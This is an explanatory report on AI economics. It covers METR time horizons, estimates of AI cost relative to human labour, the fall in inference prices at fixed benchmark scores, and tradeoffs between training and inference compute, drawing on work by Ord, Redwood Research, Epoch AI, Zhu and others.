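The formula assumes that every doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* by fitting a more flexible curve to results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty barely increased for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long, but rose fairly steadily outside that range. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

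80% horizons often fall between 2 and 30 minutes. If a model's success rate is almost the same across that range, a small change in its results can move its 80% horizon by many minutes. The horizons of Opus 4.5 (27 minutes) and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (32 minutes) are both close to the upper end of the range, so the five-minute difference may mean little.

Higher levels of reliability are even harder to measure. The fitted curve for Opus 4.5 implies a 95% horizon of just under two minutes and a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, but these are extrapolations. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

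A half-life model gives quite different answers. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord considers whether an agent runs the same risk of failure during every minute of the time a task takes a human. If so, the 80% horizon would be 32% of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon would be about 1.4% of it. For Opus 4.5, that would be about an hour and a half at 80% and four minutes at 99%. METR's 80% figure is 27 minutes, much lower than the model predicts, which is a reason not to rely on either formula far from the success rates that researchers have measured.

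A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance of completing each task of that length. The results for GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, have already shown this.

### Ord's estimate of hourly costs

METR's headline time horizons measure what a model can do when cost is hardly a constraint. Testers let the model keep working until more tokens bring little improvement. An increase in the horizon could therefore come from a better model, more spending, or both.

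Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) estimates a model's hourly cost by dividing the cost of a task at the model's 50% horizon by the length of that horizon in human time. If the horizon is two hours and running the model on a task of that length costs $20, the hourly cost is $10. Ord couldn't use METR's total spending directly because some models had used many times more tokens than they needed to reach their best performance.

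Ord instead used a chart that METR had published with its evaluation of GPT-5. It shows how the time horizon of each model grows with spending, with both axes on logarithmic scales. If the cost is x and the horizon is y, every point with the same hourly cost, r, satisfies

log y = log x − log r,

so a constant hourly cost appears as a straight line with a slope of 1. Lines further to the left represent lower hourly costs.

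For each model, Ord drew the leftmost of these lines that touches its curve. He calls the point of contact the *sweet spot*, where the hourly cost is lowest. Before that point, a 10% increase in spending extends the horizon by more than 10%, and after it by less. He also marked a *saturation point*, where the slope has fallen to a tenth, so a 10% increase in spending extends the horizon by 1%. Ord acknowledges that the choice of a tenth is somewhat arbitrary.

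| Worker | Point on the chart | Hourly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Human engineer | Lowest cost | $120 |
| Grok 4 | Sweet spot | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Start of its final plateau | $13 |
| GPT-5 | Horizon of about 45 minutes | $13 |
| GPT-5 | Horizon of 2 hours | $120 |
| o3 | Sweet spot | $40 |
| o3 | Full horizon of 1.5 hours | $350 |

By these figures, it costs about $10 for GPT-5 to reach a 45-minute horizon and $240 to reach a two-hour one, so a horizon 2.7 times as long costs about 25 times as much. At its full horizon, o3 cost almost three times as much per hour as a person and failed half the time.

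Models on the chart with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at their sweet spots and at their saturation points. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. If the trend continued, models would be too expensive for practical use when they first reached a new time horizon, and real-world applications would fall further behind METR's trend.

Ord also gave reasons to doubt the result. METR appeared to have estimated the costs of o3 and GPT-5 from those of o1, so the true figures could be several times lower. The chart included only a few models, and some of the curves jumped at the end because those models didn't submit an answer until their budget was about to run out. He had not plotted hourly cost against release date, which would be the most direct test of whether it was rising. A similar METR chart used token counts instead of dollars.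 In it, longer horizons still went with higher token use, but OpenAI's reasoning models were closer to the others.

### Longer tasks and higher cost shares

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replied to this line of argument in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. The post gives two reasons why the inference cost of a task might rise. The model may be doing a larger task, which would also cost more if a person did it, or it may be using more compute relative to the cost of a person doing the same task. Only the second makes AI less competitive, so the post argues for tracking AI cost as a share of human cost.

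Suppose a person costs $120 an hour and a model can do one-hour tasks for $4, or 3.3% of the human cost. If its successor can do eight-hour tasks for $32, spending per task has risen eightfold but is still 3.3% of the human cost. Developers could repeat that kind of improvement many times. If the successor instead costs $480 for an eight-hour task, that is 50% of the $960 a person would cost, a 15-fold rise in the percentage. Another 15-fold rise would bring it to 750%.

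Redwood Research expects a model's cost to rise at first in proportion to task length, much as a person's does. Near the model's limit, extending the horizon further takes much larger increases in spending. With a better model, cost can stay proportional up to longer task lengths. Redwood suggests that most of the progress in 2025 was of this kind, although some results, such as gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, probably involved spending much more relative to human cost.

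The post's charts use invented data, labelled as such, so they illustrate an expectation and can't show that Ord is wrong. Ord had also already allowed for task length. Dividing his hourly cost by the human wage gives the measure Redwood Research recommends, which is the AI's cost as a share of the human cost. GPT-5's $13 an hour is 11% of the human cost, and o3's $350 is 292%. Rising costs per task can mislead anyone who ignores task length. Ord and Redwood Research broadly agree on the measure but disagree about how it has changed.

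The share also varies with the task, even for one model. In Ord's figures, GPT-5 costs 11% as much as a person at a 45-minute horizon and 100% as much at two hours. METR describes a similar measure, the human cost of reaching a given score divided by the model's cost. It notes that this ratio is the same at every score only if the two cost curves have the same shape on a logarithmic axis.

### What METR's data show

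In METR's 2025 paper, more than 80% of the AI agents' successful runs cost less than 10% of what it would have cost to pay a person $143.61 an hour for the same work. That figure excludes failed runs, and it doesn't show whether the agents' costs were rising relative to a person's.

METR has since released its raw results, including token counts for most runs. A follow-up on Redwood Research's blog used them to estimate costs for a longer series of models. It found that in successful runs on tasks close to each model's 50% horizon, the most recent frontier models typically cost about 3% as much as a person, with no upward trend across successive models. When the analysis counted only successes that cost less than a set share of human cost, time horizons still doubled about every three months, even when that share was 1/32 (about 3%).

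The follow-up also explains why Ord's figures are so much higher. METR's chart shows the most a model was allowed to spend on each task, and most tasks cost less. Successes on much longer tasks also raise the fitted 50% horizon, so the limit must be high enough to cover them. GPT-5's successes on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29, but Ord's method requires a limit of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range. Dividing that limit by the horizon greatly overstates the cost of a typical task at the horizon.

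These results also have weaknesses. Successful runs tend to be cheaper, and at the 50% horizon about half of all runs fail. If failures cost as much as successes, a share of 3% becomes about 6% when failures are counted. Counting them had a larger effect on o1 and o3, whose failed runs were expensive. The data give only each run's total tokens, so the analysis assumes that half were input and half output, although the two have different prices. The models also didn't all run in the same harness.

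The cost of human labor is uncertain too. On the issues from METR's own software, contractors took about 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, who knew the code. A model that costs 6% as much as a contractor would cost 30% to 108% as much as a maintainer at the same hourly wage. METR designed most of its tasks to need little background knowledge, so the difference should be smaller on those tasks. But a company may well be comparing the model with an employee who knows its systems.

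Even so, the follow-up is better evidence than Ord's chart on whether cost shares have risen. It covers more models, uses the amount spent on each task and doesn't apply o1's prices to o3 and GPT-5. On METR's tasks, the longer horizons don't appear to have come mainly from higher spending relative to human cost.

### When the budget keeps growing

That conclusion may not apply to open-ended work, where a worker can always look for a further improvement. In July 2026, METR published a measure for such tasks called the *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. At smaller budgets the agent achieves more, and at larger ones the person does. METR (2026) notes that time horizons don't fully specify a budget, which matters more when a model's work is still improving at a cost similar to a person's.

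METR tested the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Interviews with two leading contributors suggested that each 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR then ran AI agents on a version of the program that people had already optimised heavily. When METR retested the changes made by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, it found no real progress. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, GPT-5.5 improved the program by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, with spending limited to $10,000 per run. By METR's estimate, the same improvements would cost about $2,500 and $3,750 in human labour.

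The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to about $3,300. These agents therefore quickly reached the point where additional money would achieve more if spent on a person, as Ord's curves would suggest. But the newer models did better than the older ones, so the results don't support the idea that AI is becoming less competitive over time. In most runs, 70–90% of the cost came from the experiments the agents ran, which a comparison based only on tokens would leave out. METR thinks its setup made the agents run experiments inefficiently, but doubts that a better setup would change the expenditure horizons much.

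### What would settle the question

A reader's comment on the Redwood Research post proposes comparing how quickly inference costs and time horizons double. If a model's cost for a task at its 50% horizon doubles faster than the horizon, that cost is rising as a share of the cost of paying a human to do the task. If the two double at the same rate, the share is constant.

The test would be convincing only if it included everything the user pays for. METR or another evaluator could run successive models in the same harness on the same tasks, record input and output tokens separately, and add the costs of experiments, failed attempts and checking. It could then find the cheapest way to reach 50% and 80% success at each task length and divide the cost per success by the cost of a person suited to the work. Prices at each model's release would show whether a new time horizon was affordable when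 it first became possible, and later prices would show how long users had to wait for it to become affordable.

The test would also need longer tasks. METR says its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task set. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview prompted that warning in May 2026. A cost share of 3% on tasks of a few hours doesn't show what the same model would cost on work that takes a person several weeks.

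## How the price of a given performance changes over time

Estimates of how fast AI is getting cheaper range from 7% to 900-fold a year, mostly because researchers track different prices. Some follow one model, while others follow whichever model is cheapest at the time. Some use the price per token, and others use the cost of a whole test. Meanwhile, the cost of running the best available model has been rising.

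### Four prices in one market

An invented benchmark and three invented models show how these prices can diverge:

| Model | Released | Score | Price per million tokens | Tokens used | Cost of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rowan | Year 1 | 60% | $10 | 100,000 | $1.00 |
| Hazel | Year 2 | 60% | $0.50 | 200,000 | $0.10 |
| Cedar | Year 2 | 80% | $10 | 500,000 | $5.00 |

In year 2, Rowan still costs $10 per million tokens, so the *price per token of one model* has not changed. The *lowest price per token at a fixed score* has fallen 20-fold, because Hazel matches Rowan's 60% at $0.50 per million tokens. But Hazel uses twice as many tokens as Rowan, so the *lowest price of running the benchmark at a fixed score*, or the fixed-performance price, has fallen only tenfold, from $1 to $0.10. The *price of running the best current model* has risen fivefold, from $1 for Rowan to $5 for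 Cedar.

The fixed-performance price can fall while the price of the best model rises because the two prices are for different scores. If the pattern continues in year 3, a new model matches Cedar's 80% for $0.50, a tenth of Cedar's price, and the new leader costs $25. A user who is content with 60% pays less every year. A user who always stays one year behind the leader pays $0.10 in year 2 and $0.50 in year 3, the same fivefold increase faced by a user who always buys the best model.

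Companies have rarely changed the price of an existing model. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) found only one such change for a proprietary model in price records from April 2024 to November 2025. Larger cuts came in 2026. *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that OpenAI lowered the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%.

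Average token prices fall faster when new models replace old ones. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates that token prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones, or fall by 47% and 36% a year. Researchers find much faster declines when they track the price of the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score.

### Token prices at a fixed score

The range of 9× to 900× a year comes from *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*, by Cottier, Snodin and colleagues at Epoch AI (2025). They used the scores of well-known models on six benchmarks as milestones. For each milestone, they listed the models that later matched or beat that score at a new low price per token, and fitted a trend to those prices. Across the 21 milestones in their table, the median rate of decline is roughly 50× a year.

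Four of the milestones show why the rates vary so much. GPQA Diamond is a PhD-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology.

| Score to match | First price per million tokens | Last price per million tokens | Fitted fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU (68%) | $2.00, March 2023 | $0.07, October 2024 | 9× |
| GPT-4 on MMLU (86%) | $37.50, March 2023 | $0.18, February 2025 | 16× |
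| GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond (33%) | $37.50, March 2023 | $0.12, December 2024 | 40× |
| GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond (53%) | $7.50, May 2024 | $0.12, December 2024 | About 900× |

The 900× figure is based on only four models and extrapolates from seven months, in which the price fell about 60-fold. Both GPQA Diamond series end with the same model at the same price, Microsoft's phi-4, but the GPT-4o series started 14 months later, so its annual rate is far higher. Phi-4's low price was also partly due to GPT-4o, which had generated some of its training data. Cottier and colleagues warn that the fastest falls were recent and might not last.

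### The cost of running the whole benchmark

A price per token doesn't account for how many tokens a model needs, so Gundlach and colleagues estimated the cost of running each benchmark. They recovered old token prices from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, and took the lowest price from any provider. They multiplied these prices by the number of tokens each model had used in Epoch AI's tests. Their largest sample, for GPQA Diamond, has 138 prices for 93 models. The sample for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, has 21 prices for 19 models.

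Their main regression is

log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · t,

where logit(score) is the log-odds of the benchmark score and t is time in years. The coefficient β₁ captures how much more it costs to get a better score, and β₂ is the yearly change in log cost at the same score. With natural logarithms, the cost falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) a year. A β₂ of −1.67, for example, means a fall of about 5.3×.

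The main results use only models on the Pareto frontier. They exclude any model that an earlier one beat on both score and cost, since a buyer who cared only about those two things would not choose it.

| Benchmark | Prices on the frontier | Fall in cost per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 53 | 5.3× | 2.4–11.5× |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 42 | 11.7× | 5.3–25.9× |
| SWE-bench Verified | 13 | 4.7× | 0.68–32× |

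Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as a fall of 5× to 10× a year. The estimate for software engineering could easily be wrong, because its interval extends down to 0.68. A factor below 1 means a rise in cost, in this case of almost half each year. When the regression includes models that are not on the frontier, the estimated annual falls shrink to 3.8× for GPQA Diamond, 7.0× for mathematics and 1.6× for software.

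Part of the fall in price comes from cheaper chips and stronger competition. To remove the effect of competition, the researchers used open-weight models, which rival providers can all sell, so prices should stay close to the cost of the hardware. These models became about 4.6× cheaper a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7× on mathematics. Hardware of a given performance became 30% cheaper each year, a factor of 1.43. Dividing out the hardware gain leaves about 3× a year, which the researchers attribute to algorithmic progress. They count as algorithmic progress any improvement outside hardware that lowers the cost of running a model at a given score, including better training data and distillation.

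The 3× figure depends on the choice of models. Across all open-weight models, the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score fell by only 1.2× a year before the hardware adjustment, and the uncertainty interval includes an increase in cost. The method also assumes that profit margins on open-weight models stayed about the same. Roytburg reports evidence of a price war among DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which would make prices fall faster than the technology improved.

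Over the same period, the cost of running record-setting models on the three benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, depending on the benchmark. These rates are rough because each trend relies on only five to seven models. Costs can rise even when inference gets cheaper. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, inference becomes 10 times cheaper but the next improvement takes 100 times as much of it, so the new record costs 10 times as much as the old one. Their regressions, which control for cost, suggest that higher spending accounts for much of the progress on GPQA Diamond and less of it on the other two benchmarks.

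### Why the estimates disagree

Token use explains part of the gap between 5–10× and Epoch AI's median of 50×. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, needed about seven times as many tokens as Qwen2.5-72B. If a new model used seven times as many tokens but cost 40 times less per token, running the tests would be only about six times cheaper.

Gundlach and colleagues also cite their larger samples. Epoch AI fitted each trend to four to nine prices, so a single cheap model could greatly change the slope.

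They also suggest that Epoch AI's longer period captured unusually fast changes in the market's early days. This explanation is less convincing because, in Epoch AI's fitted trends, prices fell faster for later milestones. They fell by about 9× to 75× a year for the milestones that models had first reached by mid-2023, and by about 180× to 900× a year for those first reached in 2024.

The price of a given score seems to fall fastest just after a model first reaches it. Emberson and Roodman's Epoch AI report *The plunging price of thought* (2026) estimated the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, allowing for different models, reasoning settings and token budgets. The cost fell by an average of 47% a quarter, or about 13× a year. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, the report puts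 the fall at about 66% a quarter when a score is new and 32% after two years. Those rates correspond to about 75× a year at first and under 5× later. The pattern was clear on three of the five benchmarks.

Gundlach and colleagues' results also fit this explanation. When they grouped models by GPQA Diamond score, the cost fell by a factor of 31 a year in the highest group and only 1.7 in the lowest. A single average rate is therefore a poor guide to how fast the price of a particular score will fall. The price of this year's best performance will probably fall faster than the price of a level first reached two years ago.

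The best-known example in Emberson and Roodman's report is one of the faster price declines. In early 2025, a 75% score on GPQA Diamond cost about $0.30 per question with one of OpenAI's o3 models. By mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna reached roughly the same score for $0.0004 per question. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) puts the decline at about 725-fold in under 18 months. At the average rate of decline, 47% a quarter, the price would have fallen only about 45-fold in that time.

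The 13× rate also covers a shorter period than some summaries suggest. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) applies it to the past five years, but *The price of AI is crashing* (Tom's Hardware) notes that the measurements begin in 2023 and that the earlier part of the curve is extrapolated.

### A price index for the whole market

Governments measure inflation with price indices, which have to cover a whole market, not just its cheapest products. The usual approach for software is a *matched-model index*, which tracks the price of each existing product from month to month. A new product enters the comparison only in its second month, so the index leaves out any improvement that came with its launch. In the invented market, a matched-model index would show no change between year 1 and year 2, because Rowan's price stayed the same.

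*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compares this approach with a *hedonic* index, which adjusts for quality. Zhu collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, dated February 2024 to August 2026. Zhu also estimated the capability of 782 models from 4,605 benchmark scores, using a method similar to that of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The main index uses models with both a price and a capability estimate.

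The regression is

log(price) = α + βθ + δₜ,

where θ is the model's capability, β is the extra log price that buyers pay for one more unit of it, and δₜ is the effect of the month. If δₜ falls between two months, a model of the same capability has become cheaper. Zhu re-estimates the regression over successive 13-month windows, because the value of β changes over time.

From January 2025 to July 2026, the matched-model index fell by 0.07 a year in log price, or 7%. The hedonic index fell by 0.51, or about 40%, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The average posted price of the models on sale actually rose by 0.07 a year in logs. But their capability also rose, and at the estimated β that improvement was worth 0.58 a year, which gives

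0.07 − 0.58 = −0.51.

The entire fall in quality-adjusted prices therefore comes from better models at similar prices. It happened in steps, as new models appeared. February and September 2025 together account for half of it, and much of September's fall came from GPT-5 nano, the cheapest version of GPT-5. Zhu's index shows no clear fall from January to July 2026.

These figures replace the better-known ones from the first version of *The Price of Intelligence*, which appeared in August 2026 and gave 0.10 a year for the matched-model index and 0.73 for the hedonic one. That version included August 2026, the only month for which Zhu took prices from live web pages instead of archived ones. Most of the listings changed with the source, but the models he could price in both July and August had a median price change of zero. He concluded that the August drop reflected the change of source and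 ended the main analysis in July.

The revised rate is still uncertain, because it depends on the capability scale. Zhu found signs of possible contamination in six of the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones. Removing those six left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998, but it lowered the estimated annual fall in log price from 0.51 to 0.34. The estimate changed because it depends on the distances between models on the scale as well as their order. Depending on the benchmarks and on how he handled errors in the capability estimates, the fall ranged from 0.34 to 0.89 a year, or 29% to 59%.

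Even a fall of 59% a year is much slower than Emberson and Roodman's 13×, which is a fall of 92%. Zhu's main index covers all models on sale, including ones that cost more than their capability justifies, but the lowest price per token above two fixed levels of capability, which he also tracked, fell by only 37% and 57% a year. This may be because a cheap model can match one benchmark score more easily than broad capability across many tests. Zhu's prices are also per token, so they don't reflect savings from models that need fewer tokens.

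Zhu tried to measure the price per completed task too, by multiplying each model's token price by the number of output tokens it needs for a fixed set of tests. The first version concluded that this price had stopped falling, because reasoning models used more tokens. Zhu has withdrawn that conclusion. In the revised paper, even the direction of the change depends on the months covered and the form of the index:

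| Start of series (all end in July 2026) | Change per year in log price | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | +0.31 | −0.61 to +1.45 |
| September 2025 | +0.79 | −0.16 to +1.75 |
| March 2026 | −0.48 | −1.45 to +0.62 |

Every interval includes zero. The main problem is that Artificial Analysis measured the token counts only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to apply them to all earlier months. The data also include only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier, so Zhu's result is not evidence against theirs.

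### What posted prices leave out

All of these studies use prices as a substitute for costs, but the two can move separately. OpenAI's 80% cut to Luna's price made every score for which Luna was the cheapest option five times cheaper, without requiring any change to the model. Emberson and Roodman suggest that new capabilities carry a scarcity premium, which shrinks as competitors catch up. If so, some of the rapid early fall in price comes from shrinking profit margins.

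A company may also sell below cost to win customers or offer a model free for a while, and a later price increase would then be weak evidence about the technology. Gundlach and colleagues removed prices of zero because they considered them promotional, but they could not identify smaller subsidies.

Posted prices leave out discounts for large commitments, enterprise contracts and *batch* jobs, where the customer accepts a delay. Zhu found that one model had three prices at its release: the developer's discounted launch price, the price a comparison site recorded, and resellers' prices. If discounts grew over the period he studied, the prices buyers paid fell faster than his index.

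*Caching* can make an even larger difference for agents. A provider can store the intermediate results of processing a text and charge less when the model reads that text again. Gundlach and colleagues put the price of cached tokens at roughly a tenth of the usual price. If an agent reads a million tokens and 900,000 of them are cached, the user pays the price of 190,000 uncached tokens, a saving of 81%. Caching is a large part of the cost of running SWE-bench Verified. The researchers had no historical cache prices, so they used current ones throughout, which is another reason to doubt their software estimate.

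Price also depends on speed. Providers can serve more users per chip if each user accepts slower answers, so the cheapest offer may be too slow for some uses. Gundlach and colleagues chose the cheapest provider, so their trend applies to users who can wait.

### What firms actually paid

Data from Ramp, a corporate spending platform, avoid some of these problems because they show what American businesses paid. Roytburg reports that the effective price per million tokens fell 41%, from a peak of $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68 in September. The average price had fallen since 1 August by 38% for OpenAI, to $0.48, and by 22% for Anthropic, to $0.90.

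Ramp's chief economist attributes the fall to price cuts and to customers switching to cheaper models. Frontier models' share of usage dropped from about 53% in early August to 45% by September. Switching can lower the average price a firm pays even when no model becomes cheaper. If a firm moves half its tokens from a $2 model to a $0.40 model, its average price falls by 40%.

Ramp's figures therefore do not measure the price of a fixed level of performance. They can fall because firms accept weaker models, or because a new mid-tier model does the same work as an older, more expensive one. They can also rise when performance improves. The average price that Anthropic's customers paid rose after the launch of Fable 5, and OpenAI's rose with GPT-5.6 Sol, but both later fell. Open-source and Chinese models hardly affect the figures, since only 3.6% of businesses on Ramp's platform use them.

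The Ramp data are also consistent with Zhu's finding that quality-adjusted list prices did not clearly fall in the first seven months of 2026. Firms could pay less by switching models or getting discounts, neither of which would lower his index. Some of the price cuts also came in August, after his main period ended.

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in September 2026 that she would like enterprise customers to pay only for completed work rather than by the token. Such prices would show the cost per success directly, if buyer and seller agreed on what counted as completed.

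### A fixed score is not fixed reliability

Comparing prices at fixed performance means treating models with the same benchmark score as equally useful, even though a cheaper model can reach the same average while missing questions that the older model always answered correctly. A company whose product depends on correct answers to those questions would lose reliability if it switched to the cheaper model.

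Developers may also optimise their models for popular benchmarks, so a new model can match an older one's score without matching it on other work. Emberson and Roodman conclude that this can't explain the whole fall in price. It could still make the price of a benchmark score fall faster than the price of reliable work. High scores also don't guarantee reliability. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest on its capability index, but none met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee.

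When a person has to check a model's answers, cheaper inference saves much less than the fall in benchmark price suggests. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time and each check costs $1. At 30 cents an answer, a verified correct answer costs $1.30 / 0.75, or $1.73, on average. At $0.0004 an answer, it costs $1.33. A 750-fold fall in the price of the model's answers therefore lowers the price of a verified correct answer by only 23%.

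## Separating gains in the model from gains in spending

The price of reaching a fixed score falls every year, so some progress doesn't depend on spending more per answer. Record scores are harder to interpret, because the model that sets a new record usually costs more to run than the one it beat. Working out how much of the improvement came from the extra spending requires estimating how training and inference compute substitute for each other. The answer also depends on whether one counts the change in the model or the change in spending first.

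### Exchange rates between training and inference

Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, estimated how much of one kind of compute could replace the other at the same performance. Their figures predate reasoning models. Converted from powers of ten, the main ones are:

| Technique | Training compute | Inference compute per use | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
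| Overtraining a smaller model | 16 times more | 5 times less | Scaling law for language models |
| Pruning | 5 times more | 10 times less | Image models |
| Tree search | 10 times less | 40 times more | The board game Hex |
| Repeated attempts, costly checking | 10 times less | 28 times more | Code and mathematics |
| Repeated attempts, cheap checking | 1,000 times less | 1 million times more | Code and mathematics |

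*Overtraining*, or training a smaller model on extra text, has a limit. In the loss formula from Hoffmann and colleagues, extra text reduces only the part of the loss that comes from finite data, so a model that is too small can never match a compute-optimal one. With their published exponents, the smallest model that could match it has about a tenth as many parameters. Developers have steadily increased overtraining. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, estimates that parameter counts, relative to the compute-optimal number, have halved about every 15 months.

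*Pruning* removes the weights closest to zero, retrains the rest and repeats. If each round removes 20% of the remaining weights, the model reaches a tenth of its original size after about ten rounds, and the total training compute is about 4.5 times that of a single run.

The exchange rate between training and tree search, the kind of look-ahead that AlphaGo Zero used, depends on how well the system already plays. At a low level of play, a Hex program could replace a tenfold increase in training with about 40 times as much search. Close to perfect play, this trade was no longer possible, because a larger network could not reach that level without more search.

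The millionfold increase in inference compute for repeated attempts is still small compared with training compute. Villalobos and Atkinson note that the compute for a single inference is usually close to the square root of the training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, that is 10¹² FLOP, and a million times as much is still only a millionth of the training run. This tradeoff works for one hard problem whose answers are easy to check, but a company could not offer it to every customer.

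As a rule of thumb, they expected each technique to cut one kind of compute by a factor of ten while raising the other by somewhat more than a factor of ten. They had no estimate for chain-of-thought reasoning, which soon became the most important technique. They also expected widely sold models to use little inference compute, with heavy use reserved for a few users, but reasoning models have since made heavy inference an ordinary product.

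Ruiloba Portilla's newer estimate is that cutting training compute by a factor of ten requires about 25 times (10^1.4) as much inference compute. His token counts suggest a smaller increase. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, while models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million, or 14 times as many. Smaller models also use less compute per token. If the models trained with less compute had a third of the parameters, as compute-optimal training would imply, they would use less than five times as much inference compute. The comparison also mixes developers and release dates, so some of the difference may come from better methods.

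His cleanest comparison uses two OpenAI models released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger model was trained with nine times as much compute and scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, its score also rose about five times as fast with extra tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests customer-service agents, the smaller model's score rose faster, perhaps because the tasks were easy enough for it. There is probably no single exchange rate between training and inference compute that holds for all tasks.

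Distillation resembles overtraining from the user's point of view: the developer pays for the teacher once, and every answer from the student costs less.

Reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason at greater length raises training and inference compute together. The trained model benefits from long chains of reasoning that would have helped the original model much less. Because each kind of compute makes the other more effective, it is hard to attribute the gain to either one.

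### Why a developer might spend similar amounts on both

When training and inference can substitute for each other, a developer can choose the cheapest combination. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, written before reasoning models changed this tradeoff, argued that this should lead developers to spend similar amounts on each.

Suppose that training a model with ten times as much compute reduces the compute needed for inference tenfold at the same quality. A developer that uses 1 zettaFLOP (10²¹ FLOP) for training and 100 for inference could then use 10 for each, which would reduce its total from 101 zettaFLOP to 20.

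More generally, suppose that β powers of ten in training replace α powers of ten in inference. With T for training compute and I for all the inference over the model's lifetime, moving a distance t along this exchange changes the total to

10^(βt) · T + 10^(−αt) · I.

If the developer has found the cheapest combination of training and inference, a small shift between them can't reduce the total. That requires βT = αI, so training's share of the total is α/(α + β). With the rates in the table above, the share ranges from 37% for overtraining to 67% for repeated attempts with cheap checking. Spending on training and inference is therefore broadly similar even when the exchange rates are quite different.

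Epoch AI checked how training compute compares with inference compute using a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. A frontier model at the time was trained on roughly 10 trillion tokens, and each token took about three times as much compute in training as at inference, so training one model took an amount of compute comparable to a year of OpenAI's inference.

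OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between serving users and research and development in 2025, which also seems to fit the argument, but only if experiments count as training. If final training runs took about a tenth of research and development compute, the same as their share of spending in 2024, then serving users took about ten times as much compute as training the released models. The argument also assumes that developers can predict demand and haven't already used up the known ways to make inference more efficient.

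### Compute-equivalent gain and the tenfold figure

Researchers often compare different kinds of improvements by converting them into training compute. The *compute-equivalent gain* of a change is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement without the change. In an example from Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, an algorithm with a gain of 2× reaches the same loss with half the compute.

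The best-known figure of this kind is the tenfold gain from reasoning, which Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, published in August 2025. Epoch AI's account of GPT-5 and Ruiloba Portilla's analysis both repeat this estimate.

Ho and Berg took a family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and fitted an S-curve of benchmark score against pre-training compute. They chose a reasoning model and its likely predecessor without reasoning training. They used the curve to estimate how much pre-training compute the predecessor would have needed to match the reasoning model's score, and divided this by the amount it had used. The ratio was about 9× for o1 and GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond. Estimates across three science and mathematics benchmarks, with a similar pair of Claude models included, ranged from 1× to 100×, with a central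 estimate of about 10×.

The range matters more than the central figure, which depends on the benchmark and on guesses about which models were derived from which. The gain for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its longest reasoning was four times as large on math competition problems as on GPQA Diamond. About 10% of the benchmarks with suitable pairs of models showed essentially no benefit from reasoning.

The gain combines the effects of reasoning training and longer answers. Ho and Berg tried to separate them with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with or without extended reasoning. Each effect seemed to account for about half of the gain. Since compute-equivalent gains multiply, half of a tenfold gain is a factor of about 3.2. But even with extended reasoning switched off, the newer model wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so some of the half attributed to training also came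 from extra inference.

### Which change counts first

An invented example shows why the split can be ambiguous even with perfect data. Two models take the same test at two budgets:

| | Low budget | High budget |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20 | 30 |
| New model | 40 | 70 |

The new model at the high budget scores 50 points more than the old one at the low budget. If the user raises the budget first, the old model improves from 20 to 30 and switching models adds the other 40 points, so spending accounts for 10 of the 50 points. If the user switches models first, the score rises from 20 to 40 and the larger budget then raises it to 70, so spending accounts for 30 points.

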